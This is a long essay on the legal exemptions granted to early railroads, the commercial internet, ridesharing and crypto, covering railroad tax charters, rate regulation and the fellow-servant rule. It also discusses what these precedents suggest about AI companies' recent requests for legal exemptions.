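# Early legal exemptions for new industries: what lasted for railroads, the internet, ridesharing and crypto, and what that suggests for AI

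## What the industries asked for, and how to tell whether it lasted

New industries in the United States have often asked early on for relief from laws that bound everyone else, and legislatures, courts and regulators have often granted it. An exemption is any legal rule that frees an industry from a duty, tax, lawsuit or regulator that would otherwise apply to it. This history is relevant again because AI companies spent 2025 and 2026 asking for exemptions, and both their supporters and their critics cite earlier industries as precedent. Most of the American evidence comes from railroads, the commercial internet, ridesharing and crypto.

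### The four industries

State legislatures created the early railroad companies one at a time, passing a charter for each that set up the corporation and fixed its powers and privileges. Maryland chartered the Baltimore and Ohio in 1827, and many more charters followed over the next few decades. Without special terms, a railroad would have paid property tax like any other landowner, compensated people injured by its negligence, and served every customer at reasonable rates, as the common law required of anyone who carried goods for hire.

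The commercial internet is much younger. *The Song Remains the Same* (Werbach, 2018) starts its account with Mosaic, the first graphical web browser, in 1993. The government handed the internet's backbone to private firms soon afterwards, and the browser company Netscape went public in 1995. Online firms looked a little like publishers, shops and long-distance telephone carriers. Under ordinary law, a publisher is liable for the libels it prints, a shop collects sales tax, and a long-distance carrier pays local carriers for access to their lines.

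Uber launched in San Francisco in 2010 and Lyft in 2012. (Werbach prefers "ride-hailing" to "ridesharing" because the drivers aren't already making the same trip.) Most big cities allowed only licensed taxis and car services to carry paying passengers, and many limited the number of taxis. Uber did not fit either category well, and it usually started operating anyway. At the end of 2014 it operated in 276 cities, only 17 of which had passed ordinances authorizing it.

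Crypto began with the launch of Bitcoin in January 2009, and its legal troubles grew with the 2017 boom in sales of new digital tokens. Anyone who sells securities to the American public must ordinarily register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and disclose the risks. Exchanges that trade securities must register too, and businesses that move other people's money generally need state licenses. Much of the industry's argument has been about whether tokens are securities.

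### Kinds of exemption

Tax relief removes or lowers a tax that others pay. Maryland's 1827 charter for the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad exempted the company's shares from state tax. A liability shield stops injured people from suing or limits what they can recover. The best-known is Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from most suits over what their users post. A safe harbor also protects against liability or enforcement, but only while the firm meets stated conditions. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a video site can avoid damages for a user's pirated clip if, among other things, it takes the clip down when the owner complains.

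Preemption is a higher government's law overriding a lower one's. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-of-center think tank, quotes several federal examples in his testimony to a House subcommittee (Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). Since 1978 no state may enforce a law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". Congress was abolishing federal control of air fares at the same time, so no government was left setting them. A clause on medical devices bars any state requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, so device makers follow federal rules instead of state ones. An industry that asks for a single national standard may therefore want either a different rule or no rule, and "preemption" can mean either. It also matters whether the federal rule is a floor, which lets states set stricter ones, or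 a ceiling, like the device clause, which does not.

Sometimes lawmakers or regulators put a new business in a legal category with lighter duties. In 1983 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that computer-based "enhanced services" did not owe local telephone companies the access charges that long-distance carriers paid. Dial-up internet providers later benefited from this decision, which came ten years before the Mosaic web browser. States did something similar for Uber and Lyft by writing rules for "transportation network companies" separate from the rules for taxis.

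A moratorium stops governments from making or enforcing a kind of law for a set time. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 was a moratorium that barred states and cities from taxing internet access and from levying taxes that singled out online trade. It had a sunset clause, so it would end on a set date unless Congress renewed it. Congress renewed it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

The easiest kind of exemption to overlook is non-enforcement, in which a regulator chooses not to apply a law that remains on the books. Skype offered telephone calls over the internet while ignoring communications regulation, and the FCC declined to classify such calls as a telecommunications service. Thierer's *What 20 Years of Internet Law Teaches Us About Innovation Policy* calls the general pattern "spontaneous private deregulation", in which new firms gain freedom although nobody has changed the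 law. Such an exemption takes almost no effort to win, but it is also the most fragile kind, because a new commissioner can end it without new legislation.

### Five facts about each exemption

Comparing a railroad charter with a crypto bill requires the same five facts about each: what the industry or its allies asked for, who asked, what a legislature, court or regulator granted, how many years the grant lasted, and what ended or narrowed it.

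A statute's age can overstate how long an exemption lasted, because judges can shrink its effect without any change to the text. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from suit. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a committed defender of the law, objected that its main value had been getting bad cases thrown out as early as possible. The law is thirty years old, but it no longer gives the same protection, so recording it only as "1996 to the present" would be misleading.

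In the case of online sales tax, who asked for the exemption, who granted it and how much companies still used it matter as much as the dates. For years Amazon argued that it should not have to collect sales tax in states where it did not operate, and that it could not keep track of hundreds of local rates. It was protected by a rule the Supreme Court had set for mail-order sellers in 1967 and kept in 1992, under which a state could not make a seller collect the tax unless the seller had a physical presence there. The Internet Tax Freedom Act did not provide this protection because, as Werbach points out, it never stopped a state from applying the same tax online and offline. The Court's rule held for 51 years, until the Court overturned it in 2018. Amazon had given up much of the benefit well before then, by collecting the tax in almost half the states.

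### Why the request and the grant need separate entries

A legislature may grant something that no large industry demanded. When Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, online trade was tiny next to ordinary retail. Google and Facebook later benefited greatly from Section 230, but they cannot have lobbied for it because they did not exist when Congress enacted it. Chander (2014), in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, argues that the executive, Congress and the courts each set out to help internet businesses, in what he calls "a kind of cobbled industrial policy". He later wrote for Project Liberty that Section 230 did more for internet innovation than its sponsors could have imagined. If he is right, the sponsors' intentions are a poor guide to how much they granted.

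An industry can also lose in the legislature and win in court. Online companies' most public fight in 1996 was against the Communications Decency Act, which prohibited indecent speech online. When it became law that February, the largest web services turned their pages black in protest. The following year the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions under the First Amendment, but Section 230, part of the same act, survived. Chander sees an older parallel in the legal historian Morton Horwitz's thesis that nineteenth-century American judges softened liability rules to help industry, at the expense of the people it injured. Chander also cites several historians who dispute this thesis. Even the possibility that Horwitz is right is reason enough to look at court decisions as well as statutes.

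Merging requests and grants into one entry leads to errors. A list of requests alone would leave out the Supreme Court's mail-order rule. Somebody who looks only at grants will mistake every exemption for a lobbying victory and miss requests that failed, such as the 2025 proposal for a federal moratorium on state AI laws. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) set out to explain that proposal while it was still before Congress.

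### How internet firms came round to government

Requests also change as an industry ages. Werbach gives the fullest account of this for the internet. As a lawyer at the FCC, he helped write the Clinton administration's 1997 white paper on electronic commerce, whose first principle was that "the private sector should lead".

In the mid-1990s the people Werbach calls cyberlibertarians argued that governments could not regulate the internet because it crossed borders, and should not even if they could, because online communities had a right to govern themselves. John Perry Barlow, a former Grateful Dead lyricist, made both arguments in his 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", and the defeat of the indecency rules a year later seemed to prove him right.

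The practical claim failed within a decade. Yahoo gave in to a French court's demand that it remove Nazi memorabilia from its auction site, although the servers were in the United States and American law protected the sales. Napster, a music-sharing service, closed after courts found that it was contributing to copyright infringement. China filtered traffic between its network and the rest of the world.

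Meanwhile some internet companies had started asking the government for help. Netscape assisted the Justice Department's 1998 antitrust case against Microsoft, and Netscape's lawyer organized other technology companies in support. Online retailers backed the Internet Tax Freedom Act. In the following decade startups lobbied for network neutrality, rules to stop broadband companies from favoring some services on their lines over others. Google, which grew after the Microsoft case, built a lobbying operation early.

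Werbach concludes that new industries begin by resisting regulation and end by welcoming government, and he expected Uber and Airbnb to do the same. In his three examples, though, the firms welcomed government restraints on others, namely Microsoft, state and local tax collectors, and the broadband carriers. They were learning to use the state, which is not quite the same as accepting duties of their own. He partly concedes this when he writes that they endorsed specific actions to fix specific problems. Amazon's decision to collect sales tax is better evidence that firms came to accept regulation, though the states had been pressing the company for years.

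His comparison of Napster with Skype may be more useful than the general pattern. Both launched without clear legal permission. Skype benefited because a federal agency did not want to regulate internet calls. Napster had support among academics and investors, but no significant part of the government backed it.

### Two opposed readings

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, thinks the internet's legal exemptions are one reason AI companies have asked for a moratorium on state laws, immunity from antitrust law and a regulator of their own. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, September 2026), she writes that Section 230 blocked ordinary negligence and product-liability law for three decades, and that investors and executives "became accustomed to operating untethered from law". The AI companies grew up in the same culture, with many of the same investors and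 people. Her other two reasons are that AI specialists know little about law and that immunity could be worth trillions of dollars.

She objects to exemptions because she thinks investors will not fund a product that carries heavy legal risk, so the threat of lawsuits has an effect before anyone is hurt. She also argues that lawsuits bring out facts regulators have missed, as when failure-to-warn cases forced drugmakers to disclose risks. She wants stronger versions of existing law, enforced by many parties, along with new safety statutes. In an interview with the AI critic Gary Marcus that month (Marcus 2026, *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*), she complained that too many people treat repeated lawbreaking as beyond the reach of current law.

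Thierer considers the same thirty years a success. He credits bipartisan decisions in the 1990s with letting digital technology be "born free", and he asks Congress to imagine what fifty state computer bureaus would have done to it. He makes the case at greater length in *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (R Street Institute, 2024), where he praises Ira Magaziner, who helped write the Clinton white paper, for saying that governments must do something very hard for them, "which is to agree not to act". His evidence is mostly a comparison with Europe, which regulated more. He writes that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American and that it is difficult to name a major European one.

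The comparison shows a gap but not its cause. Chander, whose research received funding from Google, argues more specifically that American law lowered the risk that a lawsuit would kill a startup, while Google and Yahoo worried enough about Japanese copyright law to keep their search servers outside Japan. That supports light liability more than it supports national rules over state ones, although Section 230 provided both. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, a law review article, instead attributes the rise of American technology companies to more basic features of the country's legal and technological system, which it says the European Union has so far failed to reproduce. Chander also stresses that American users got weaker privacy protection and less recourse against the platforms. Thierer's output figures leave that out.

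The industry's critics don't all agree with Teachout either. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (December 2026), Ramzanali and Lenhart warn that stretching laws written for other industries to cover new technology builds up a debt, as hasty patches do in software. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. Teachout says the industry wants a special AI regulator because "new regulatory regimes are far easier to control than old ones". Eli Lehrer and Francesca de Quesada Covey draw on railroad history to take a position in between in R Street Institute's *AI Needs a Grange* (2026). They write that the farmers of the Grange movement wanted railroads but objected to having no say in decisions that could make or ruin a town, and that their agitation helped bring about federal regulation.

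Thierer mostly explains why an industry grew, while Teachout explains why its successors expect special treatment, so both could be right. Her explanation from habit is the easier one to check, because railroads were asking for exemptions well over a century before Section 230. If the railroads' requests looked much like the recent ones, then her third reason, money and opportunity, may explain most of them.

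## Railroad charters that bound later legislatures

Many early railroad charters contained a tax exemption that no later legislature could repeal. The Supreme Court made these exemptions permanent, without the railroads having to ask, in decisions that began with a dispute over Indian land in New Jersey. States fought the results for more than a century.

Zumbalen (1932), in *The Federal Constitution and Contract Exemptions from Taxation*, writes that the early state constitutions put no express limit on tax exemptions, and that legislatures granted them indiscriminately in special acts creating corporations for all kinds of purposes. His cases involve banks, universities and charities as well as railroads. Court records show what each company received, but seldom who asked for it or how hard they pushed for it.

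### How a grant became a contract

Ordinarily a legislature can repeal what an earlier one passed, and voters can override both by amending the state constitution. The Contract Clause of the U.S. Constitution creates an exception by forbidding states to pass any law "impairing the obligation of contracts". If a tax exemption is a contract, the state cannot repeal it. The clause does not bind Congress, so it never protected federal privileges in the same way.

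*New Jersey v. Wilson* (1812) applied this reasoning to a tax exemption. In 1758 the colony of New Jersey had agreed to buy land as a new home for the Delaware Indians, and the act authorizing the purchase provided that the land would never be taxed. In 1801 the state authorized the sale of the land, in an act that did not mention taxation. In 1804 it repealed the exemption and taxed the buyers. New Jersey's court upheld the tax, but the Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice John Marshall had already held, in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), that the Contract Clause covers a state's own contracts. He now held that the 1758 act was such a contract and that the exemption belonged to the land, so it passed to the buyers.

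*Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) did not concern taxes, but it held that a special charter becomes a binding contract between the state and the corporation once the incorporators accept it. Any exemption in the charter was therefore a term of the contract, and the state could change the terms only if the company agreed.

The Court applied this to a railroad in *Wilmington Railroad v. Reid*, from its 1871 term. North Carolina's 1833 charter had exempted the company's property and shares from "any public charge or tax whatsoever". The state later tried to tax the company's franchise (its legal right to operate), its rolling stock and its land, and the state's courts upheld the taxes. The Supreme Court reversed with no recorded dissent. Justice David Davis wrote that when a charter's terms are clear, judges must enforce it as they would any private bargain, even if they think it harms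 the public. The only remedy he saw was public opinion strong enough to stop legislators from making such grants.

Several states refused to accept that charters could bind later legislatures, and Ohio fought the idea for about a decade. Under an 1845 act, about fifty banks organized there on the understanding that they would pay the state 6 percent of their profits in place of all other taxes. In 1851 the legislature decided to tax banks like other property, and a new state constitution that year required it to tax all property. Ohio's supreme court backed the legislature, holding that no legislature could sign away the power to tax. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the banks in 1853. Two years later, in *Dodge v. Woolsey*, it added that a new constitution could not release a state from contracts that were valid under the old one. The Ohio judges gave way, then changed their minds again,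 and the U.S. Supreme Court ended the last of the cases in 1862 with two more unanimous reversals.

The dissenters in *Dodge* thought that one legislature had no power to limit the next, and that the people of a state could always undo a surrender of their taxing power. Judges kept making this argument long after the majority in *Dodge* had rejected it. In an 1875 case about the Georgia Railroad, Judge McCay of the Supreme Court of Georgia wrote that he would not hesitate to adopt it if the question were new. He asked why a legislature that could bargain away the power to tax could not also bargain away the power to set up courts.

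The best argument for enforcing the exemptions is that some companies had paid for them. Maryland's banks had to buy stock in a turnpike company to get theirs, and it would have been unfair for the state to keep the road and tax the banks anyway. But the Court did not check whether the state had received fair value. In a Missouri charity's case in 1869, Justice Davis wrote that the law presumes a sufficient exchange whenever a corporation has accepted its charter. Three justices dissented, including Samuel Miller. Ten years later, Miller wrote the opinion upholding Northwestern University's perpetual exemption, and nobody dissented.

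### What judges would not read into a charter

A state that could not repeal an exemption could still argue that it covered less than the company claimed. The Supreme Court encouraged this in *Providence Bank v. Billings* (1830). The bank claimed to be immune from taxation, though its charter did not mention it. Marshall answered that the whole community has an interest in keeping the taxing power intact, so judges should never presume that a state has given it up. He wrote that a corporation's privileges must be expressed in its charter "or they do not exist".

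Companies lost tax exemptions under this rule. Maryland had renewed its banks' charters in 1813 and 1821 with a pledge not to tax them further. When it extended the charters again in 1834, it left the pledge out, and the Supreme Court held that the immunity ended in 1845, when the term set in 1821 ran out. In 1883 the Court held that selling a railroad and its franchises does not transfer the railroad's tax immunity unless the legislature clearly intended it to. Railroads that expanded or merged could easily end up with both exempt and taxable track.

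### The Georgia Railroad's half of one percent

Georgia chartered the Georgia Railroad in 1833 to build west from Augusta. Section 15 of the charter exempted the company's stock from tax for seven years after the railroad was complete. After that, the stock was "subject to a tax not exceeding" half of one percent a year on "the net proceeds of their investments". The main line opened in about 1845, so the exemption ended in the early 1850s. The cap on the later tax had no end date.

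The tax of half a percent on net proceeds replaced the ordinary property tax, which Georgia charged on the value of what a company owned. On net proceeds of $1 million, the railroad owed $5,000. In a year without profit it owed nothing, however much its land and track were worth. The clause limited only taxes, not freight rates or accident claims.

Georgia tried to impose the ordinary property tax in 1874, but the state's supreme court blocked it. When the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Wright v. Georgia Railroad & Banking Co* (1910), the state no longer denied that the charter was a contract and instead argued about what it covered. Its lawyers suggested, rather faintly according to the Court, that the special rate had lapsed after 36 years, but that limit came from a different provision, which protected the new railroad from a competing parallel line. They also argued that "stock"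 meant only the shares held by investors, which would have left the track and trains taxable. The Court replied that the charter used "stock" for the company's capital and "shares" for the investors' holdings, and that state officials had read it that way for at least sixty years.

The largest sum at stake came from the railroad's growth in value. The charter and its early amendments had authorized $4,156,000 of capital, and by 1910 the railroad was worth about $4 million more than that. Georgia wanted to tax the excess as ordinary property. The Court held that the legislature had meant this railroad to pay tax only on its profits, however much its value grew. The exemption therefore covered about twice as much property in 1910 as it had when the railroad was new, without any new grant.

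Georgia did win on an 18-mile branch to the town of Washington. In the late 1840s the legislature had offered to let the Georgia Railroad build the branch if the $200,000 of new stock was taxable, but the company never accepted. A separate company then obtained a charter for the branch with "all the powers and privileges" of the Georgia Railroad, and the two merged under an act of 1852. The Georgia Railroad claimed that its special rate now covered the branch too. The Court disagreed, because a railroad needs certain powers to build its line and run trains but doesn't need a tax exemption.

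For many years after that ruling, no state official tried to collect property tax on the original lines. Georgia meanwhile adopted an income tax, which in 1937 was 5.5 percent of a corporation's net income. The Georgia Railroad had leased out its lines since 1881, and in 1941 the state assessed income tax on one of the companies running them, the Atlantic Coast Line. On net proceeds of $1 million, the charter tax was $5,000 and the income tax $55,000. The Atlantic Coast Line argued that the charter's limit protected it as well. This was plausible because the Supreme Court had held in 1915 that the state could not avoid the limit by charging property tax to a lessee.

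The Supreme Court of Georgia ruled for the state in *Thompson v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad Co* (1946). It reasoned that a property tax falls on property regardless of who owns it, while an income tax falls on whoever earns the income. Georgia had no income tax in 1833 and did not adopt its modern one for almost a century, so the court concluded that the legislature could not have meant to limit one. The court also noted that the Georgia Railroad had paid half of one percent of its tenant's income each year. That would have made no sense if the charter tax were an income tax, because the income belonged to the tenant.

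In *Atlantic Coast Line Railroad Co. v. Phillips* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court followed the Georgia court and held that the 1833 clause did not cover the income tax. This seems hard to reconcile with its 1910 opinion, in which it called a tax on net earnings "quite inconsistent with any other form of taxation". The Court explained that the earlier cases had concerned property taxes. It also accepted a state court's reading of the charter, which Chief Justice Roger Taney had refused to do in the Ohio bank cases. The decision left the property-tax privilege in place, so the owner still paid half of one percent instead of property tax, but the operator now paid income tax as well.

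By then Georgia was trying to end the privilege itself. The state's 1945 constitution declared every tax exemption in a corporate charter "henceforth null and void". The Georgia court wrote in its 1946 opinion that this could have no effect, because a state cannot cancel its own contract by amending its constitution. In August 1945 the revenue commissioner had already given the railroad twenty days to file full property-tax returns for 1939 through 1945, in a letter that the Supreme Court of Georgia (1948) later reproduced.

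Most of the dispute that followed was about whether the railroad could sue at all. State judges held that its suit was really against Georgia, which had not consented. In *Georgia R.R. & Banking Co. v. Redwine* (1949), a divided federal district court dismissed a second suit for the same reason, after noting that the exemption had been in litigation in one form or another for more than seventy years. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Georgia Railroad & Banking Co. v. Redwine* (1952), partly because one of Georgia's own procedures for contesting the taxes would have required more than 300 separate claims in 14 counties. The railroad won in the district court that August, and the state appealed. On February 2, 1953, the Supreme Court affirmed in *Redwine v. Georgia R.R. & Banking Co.* with a single sentence that cited its 1910 decision. Justice Hugo Black dissented, and Justice William Douglas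 wanted to hear argument.

The railroad thus kept its exemption 120 years after the charter and eight years after Georgia's voters had tried to abolish it. It is less clear how the exemption ended. Marsh (2023) writes in *Georgia Railroad* that it implied a duty to run daily passenger trains. The railroad was still carrying passengers on its freight trains in the early 1980s, a decade after Amtrak had taken over most of the country's passenger service. In November 1982 the Seaboard Coast Line acquired the company and asked to end these trains. The Georgia Public Service Commission agreed, and the last one ran on May 6, 1983. Since a buyer does not normally inherit a tax immunity, the exemption probably ended with the sale, nearly 149 years after the legislature granted it. The new owner's willingness to drop the trains also suggests that it had no exemption to protect.

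### Reserving the power to repeal

States could protect themselves better by reserving the power to change or repeal a charter than by litigating. Justice Joseph Story had pointed out this option in his separate opinion in the Dartmouth case. If a general law reserved that power before a company accepted its charter, the company had agreed to the condition, and a later repeal did not break the state's promise.

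South Carolina could tax the Northeastern Railroad despite an exemption in the company's charter, because an earlier general law had made charters subject to amendment and repeal. A lower court had blocked the state's tax officers from assessing the railroad's property, but the Supreme Court ruled for the state in *Tomlinson v. Jessup* (1872). Only a year or so before, the Court had enforced a very similar exemption granted by North Carolina, which had not kept the power to withdraw it.

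Zumbalen describes these reforms as widespread but does not count the states that adopted them. The examples he dates fall between the 1840s and 1870. A Missouri law of 1845 reserved the power to alter, suspend or repeal every later charter. Ohio's 1851 constitution required the taxation of all property. Missouri's 1865 constitution banned nearly all tax exemptions, and Illinois's 1870 constitution allowed them only by general law and for listed purposes such as schools and charities.

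When a state reserved the power to change charters only in an ordinary statute, a legislature that wanted to make a permanent grant could waive it. In 1853, Missouri's legislature chartered Washington University and a charity called the Home of the Friendless. It exempted both from tax and provided that the 1845 law reserving the power to change charters would not apply to them. When Missouri tried to tax them under its 1865 constitution, the Supreme Court held that it could not. Putting the reserved power in the state constitution prevented such waivers, because legislators cannot waive a constitution.

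None of these reforms could undo earlier grants. A reserved power is a term of the contract, so adding one after a company has accepted its charter changes the contract without the company's consent, which the Contract Clause prohibits. Georgia's legal code contained a reserved power (*Western & Atlantic Railroad v. State*, Supreme Court of Georgia). In 1875 the same court thought this power allowed the state to end the exemption of another railroad, the Central. But the Central's charter, like the Georgia Railroad's, dated from 1833. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the exemption for the Central's original line and let Georgia tax only the line of an absorbed company that had never had an exemption.

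A single company could be only partly protected. The Georgia Railroad issued 440 shares under a later amendment to its charter, and the state could tax them. At the original price of $100 each, they totaled $44,000, compared with more than $4 million of older capital that was protected.

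## How railroad rates, injuries and safety came under law

Charters gave some railroads a tax privilege that lasted more than a century, but protected them much less from other kinds of law. In their first decades, American railroads set their own rates, seldom paid workers injured on the job, and chose their own safety equipment. Between the 1870s and 1910, state legislatures and Congress took away much of that freedom.

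### Rates

Ray's *Off the Rails* gives two reasons why railroads came under the common-law duties of carriers, which included charging reasonable rates. They offered to carry anybody's goods, as wagon operators had before them, and they had built their lines using the state's power to take private land. But a farmer who thought a freight bill was too high had to sue over a few dollars, so in practice the companies charged what they liked.

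Midwestern farmers complained most about uneven rates. Several railroads might compete for traffic between two big cities, while a country station had only one, so a short trip could cost more than a long one. Between 1871 and 1874, Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed what became known as the Granger laws, after the Grange, a farmers' organization. These laws set maximum rates or created commissions to do so.

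The Supreme Court upheld state rate laws in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) and a group of railroad cases decided with it. *Munn* concerned grain warehouses in Chicago, whose owners argued that a state cap on storage charges took their property without due process. Chief Justice Morrison Waite answered that the public may control property "affected with a public interest". He advised owners who feared abuse by legislatures to go to the polls, not the courts. A few years earlier, the Court had given much the same advice to citizens who objected to railroad tax exemptions. Ray argues that Waite stretched this old phrase, which had previously covered only businesses that used powers granted by the government. Railroads had used such powers, so both the old and the new meaning covered them.

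The companies then turned to their charters. The Mobile and Ohio's Mississippi charter let it set its own tolls, but in 1886 the Court held that the legislature had not clearly given up the power to regulate them. The Georgia Railroad lost a similar argument in 1888, although the same charter protected it from property tax. The charter's tax clause gave a specific number, while its power to set tolls was general.

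Railroads had more success arguing that states had no authority over traffic that crossed their borders. The Wabash railroad had charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods to New York from Peoria, Illinois, and 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. Illinois law prohibited charging more for the shorter trip. In *Wabash v. Illinois* (October 1886), the Court held that no state could regulate the rate for an interstate trip, even for the part of the trip inside its borders. Congress had not regulated those rates either, so the ruling left them unregulated.

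That gap lasted less than four months. Congress had been debating a federal law for more than a decade, and *The Interstate Commerce Act*, a short history, lists farm groups, merchants and some railroad managers among the law's supporters. President Grover Cleveland signed the act in February 1887. It required "just and reasonable" rates, the old common-law standard. It also made railroads publish their rates, banned special discounts and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC).

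### A commission that could not set rates

The ICC could hear complaints and order a railroad to stop breaking the law, but it could not enforce its orders. If a company refused to obey, the commission had to go to court, where judges heard the evidence afresh, so a railroad could hold back its best evidence for the judges. The act also left unclear whether the ICC could replace an unreasonable rate with a lower one. The commission assumed that it could, until the Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that Congress had not given it that power. In another case that year, the Court allowed a railroad to charge more for a shorter trip than for a longer one if it faced competition at the more distant point, which was the usual reason railroads set rates this way.

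Faulkner, in *The Railroad Empire*, blames inept politicians, hostile judges and the railroads' constant opposition for leaving the commission powerless. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Slow Train Coming?*, which favors deregulation and criticizes most of the ICC's later actions, also describes the commission as weak at first. Favoritism continued. Parsons (1906) wrote a book about it, with one chapter on the act's effects, including direct rebates, and another on the substitutes for rebates.

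The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the ICC set a maximum rate when a shipper complained, which it previously could not do. The order took effect unless the railroad persuaded a court to block it, so the burden of suing shifted from the commission to the railroad. The act came 29 years after *Munn*, 19 years after the first federal act, and almost eighty years after Maryland chartered the Baltimore and Ohio.

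Historians disagree about whether the railroads opposed federal regulation. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), Gabriel Kolko argued that they wanted federal control more than the farmers did. Rate wars were costing them money, and their pools, agreements to divide traffic, kept collapsing because members cheated. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history that follows Kolko, quotes a contemporary account in which railroad managers generally favored a confederation of railroads "under governmental sanction and control".

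The 1887 act is a problem for Kolko's argument because it banned pools. Managers had wanted the government to enforce their pooling agreements, but the act made those agreements illegal, and Congress did not let the ICC approve pools until 1920. Other groups also had reasons to want a law. Independent oil producers in western Pennsylvania were behind an 1876 House bill against rebates that developed into the 1887 act, and the historian Lee Benson gave New York merchants most of the credit.

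Kolko's argument fits the Elkins Act of 1903 better than the Hepburn Act. Railroads supported the Elkins Act, which strengthened the ban on rebates, because large shippers had been forcing them to give discounts. But the historian Albro Martin argued that the ICC's refusal to allow rate increases after the Hepburn Act passed in 1906 deprived the railroads of investment. On this evidence, the railroads wanted regulation that protected them from each other and from their biggest customers, and resisted regulation that protected everybody else. Internet companies made a similar distinction a century later.

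### The fellow-servant rule

On October 30, 1837, Nicholas Farwell was driving a passenger train at Newton, Massachusetts, when it ran off the track at a switch and a wheel crushed his right hand. He blamed Whitcomb, a switchman for the same company, for leaving the switch in the wrong position. A bystander hurt in the accident could have held the railroad liable, because an employer is responsible for harm its workers carelessly do to outsiders. In *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842), Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts explained why Farwell could not.

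Shaw reasoned that a worker's rights against his employer come from their contract, and this contract did not mention injuries caused by other workers. He thought a court should not read in an implied promise to pay for them, because a worker who takes a dangerous job accepts its ordinary risks, and the law presumes that his wages reflect them. Farwell earned two dollars a day, more than he had earned as a machinist. Shaw added that workers would be safer if they had to rely on each other's care, since they could report a careless colleague, or quit if the company did nothing.

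Farwell's lawyers replied that an engineer cannot supervise a switchman he passes at speed. Shaw answered that courts would find it very hard to decide which workers were close enough to watch each other. For example, men at separate fires in a blacksmith's shop might work independently, while men hundreds of feet apart in a ropewalk (a long shed for making rope) worked on the same cord. He also thought the distinction did not matter, because the employer had made no promise in either case. He did not consider whether the extra pay came close to compensating for the loss of a hand.

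This became known as the fellow-servant rule. Shaw cited an English case and a South Carolina railroad case that had gone the same way, and he left open whether a company would be liable for a defective engine. Employers had two other defenses. Under contributory negligence, a worker who was even slightly at fault recovered nothing. Under assumption of risk, a worker who knew about a hazard and stayed on the job was treated as having accepted it. Together, the three defenses defeated most claims by injured workers.

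### Did judges subsidize industry?

The fellow-servant rule is good evidence for Morton Horwitz's thesis that nineteenth-century judges subsidized industry by limiting its legal liability. In his account, courts had once held people strictly liable for harm, without proof of carelessness. Judges then began to require proof of negligence in order "to create immunities from legal liability", a phrase quoted in *The Common-Law Background of Nineteenth-Century Tort Law* (Kaczorowski, 1990). As Wahl summarizes the thesis, the cost of the subsidy fell on farmers, workers, consumers and other people with less power.

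Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, tested this by reading all the cases he could instead of relying on the famous ones. For a 1981 article, he read every nineteenth-century tort opinion of the supreme courts of New Hampshire and California. For a 1989 article, he read those of South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware from 1800 to 1860, partly because California had almost no decisions before 1860. *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz* (Rabin 2002) reviews both articles.

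Schwartz found no earlier era of strict liability that judges could have abandoned, either in Horwitz's own cases or in New Hampshire's decisions up to 1850. He also found that courts applied the negligence standard firmly against industry. Judges were reluctant to reject a claim on the ground that the victim had also been careless, and they sometimes held railroads to a stricter standard than ordinary care. He concluded that courts made companies pay for the harm their carelessness caused, with large exceptions for injured workers and people harmed by the government.

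Schwartz's choice of states is open to question. California industrialized late, and he left out New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts because he thought historians had relied on them too much. His survey therefore omits *Farwell* and many of the busiest industrial courts of the period. Rabin accepts most of Schwartz's findings but points out that published appeals cannot show claims that nobody brought. Someone hurt by a badly made ladder, for example, usually had no right to sue a manufacturer he had not dealt with directly, so few such cases reached a supreme court.

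Kaczorowski supports Schwartz on the history. He reasoned that if judges had changed the rules to promote growth, the change should show up when railroads arrived. He traced carriers' liability from seventeenth-century England onward and found continuity, with liability based on fault already established by the eighteenth century.

Schwartz and Rabin explain the treatment of workers differently. Schwartz suggested that judges sympathized with poor sailors and identified with railroad passengers, but felt little for railroad workers. Rabin doubts this, because a railroad worker hit by a train while crossing the street would have had the same rights as anyone else. He thinks judges saw injuries at work as a matter of contract. Shaw's opinion supports Rabin. Shaw imagined that one company owned the track and another the trains, and thought the engineer might well be able to sue the switchman's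 employer then, though the engineer's job and social class would have been the same and only the contract different.

Horwitz's thesis therefore fails for passengers and bystanders, at least in the states Schwartz studied, but it describes the law's effect on workers fairly well. Shaw's rule applied equally to blacksmiths, but it benefited railroads more because their work was so dangerous. The ICC counted 1,972 railroad workers killed and 20,028 injured in the year to June 1889. Williams-Searle (2008), in *Risk, Disability, and Citizenship*, calculates that among the men who ran the trains, one in 117 died that year and one in 12 was hurt.

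### Couplers and brakes

Many of these accidents happened while workers were joining cars or stopping them. To couple two freight cars, a brakeman usually stood between them as they met and guided a metal link into place by hand. To stop a freight train, brakemen climbed along the roofs and turned a brake wheel on each car. Inventors had solutions to both problems well before the law required them. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869. By 1880, railroads had put his automatic version on 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*.

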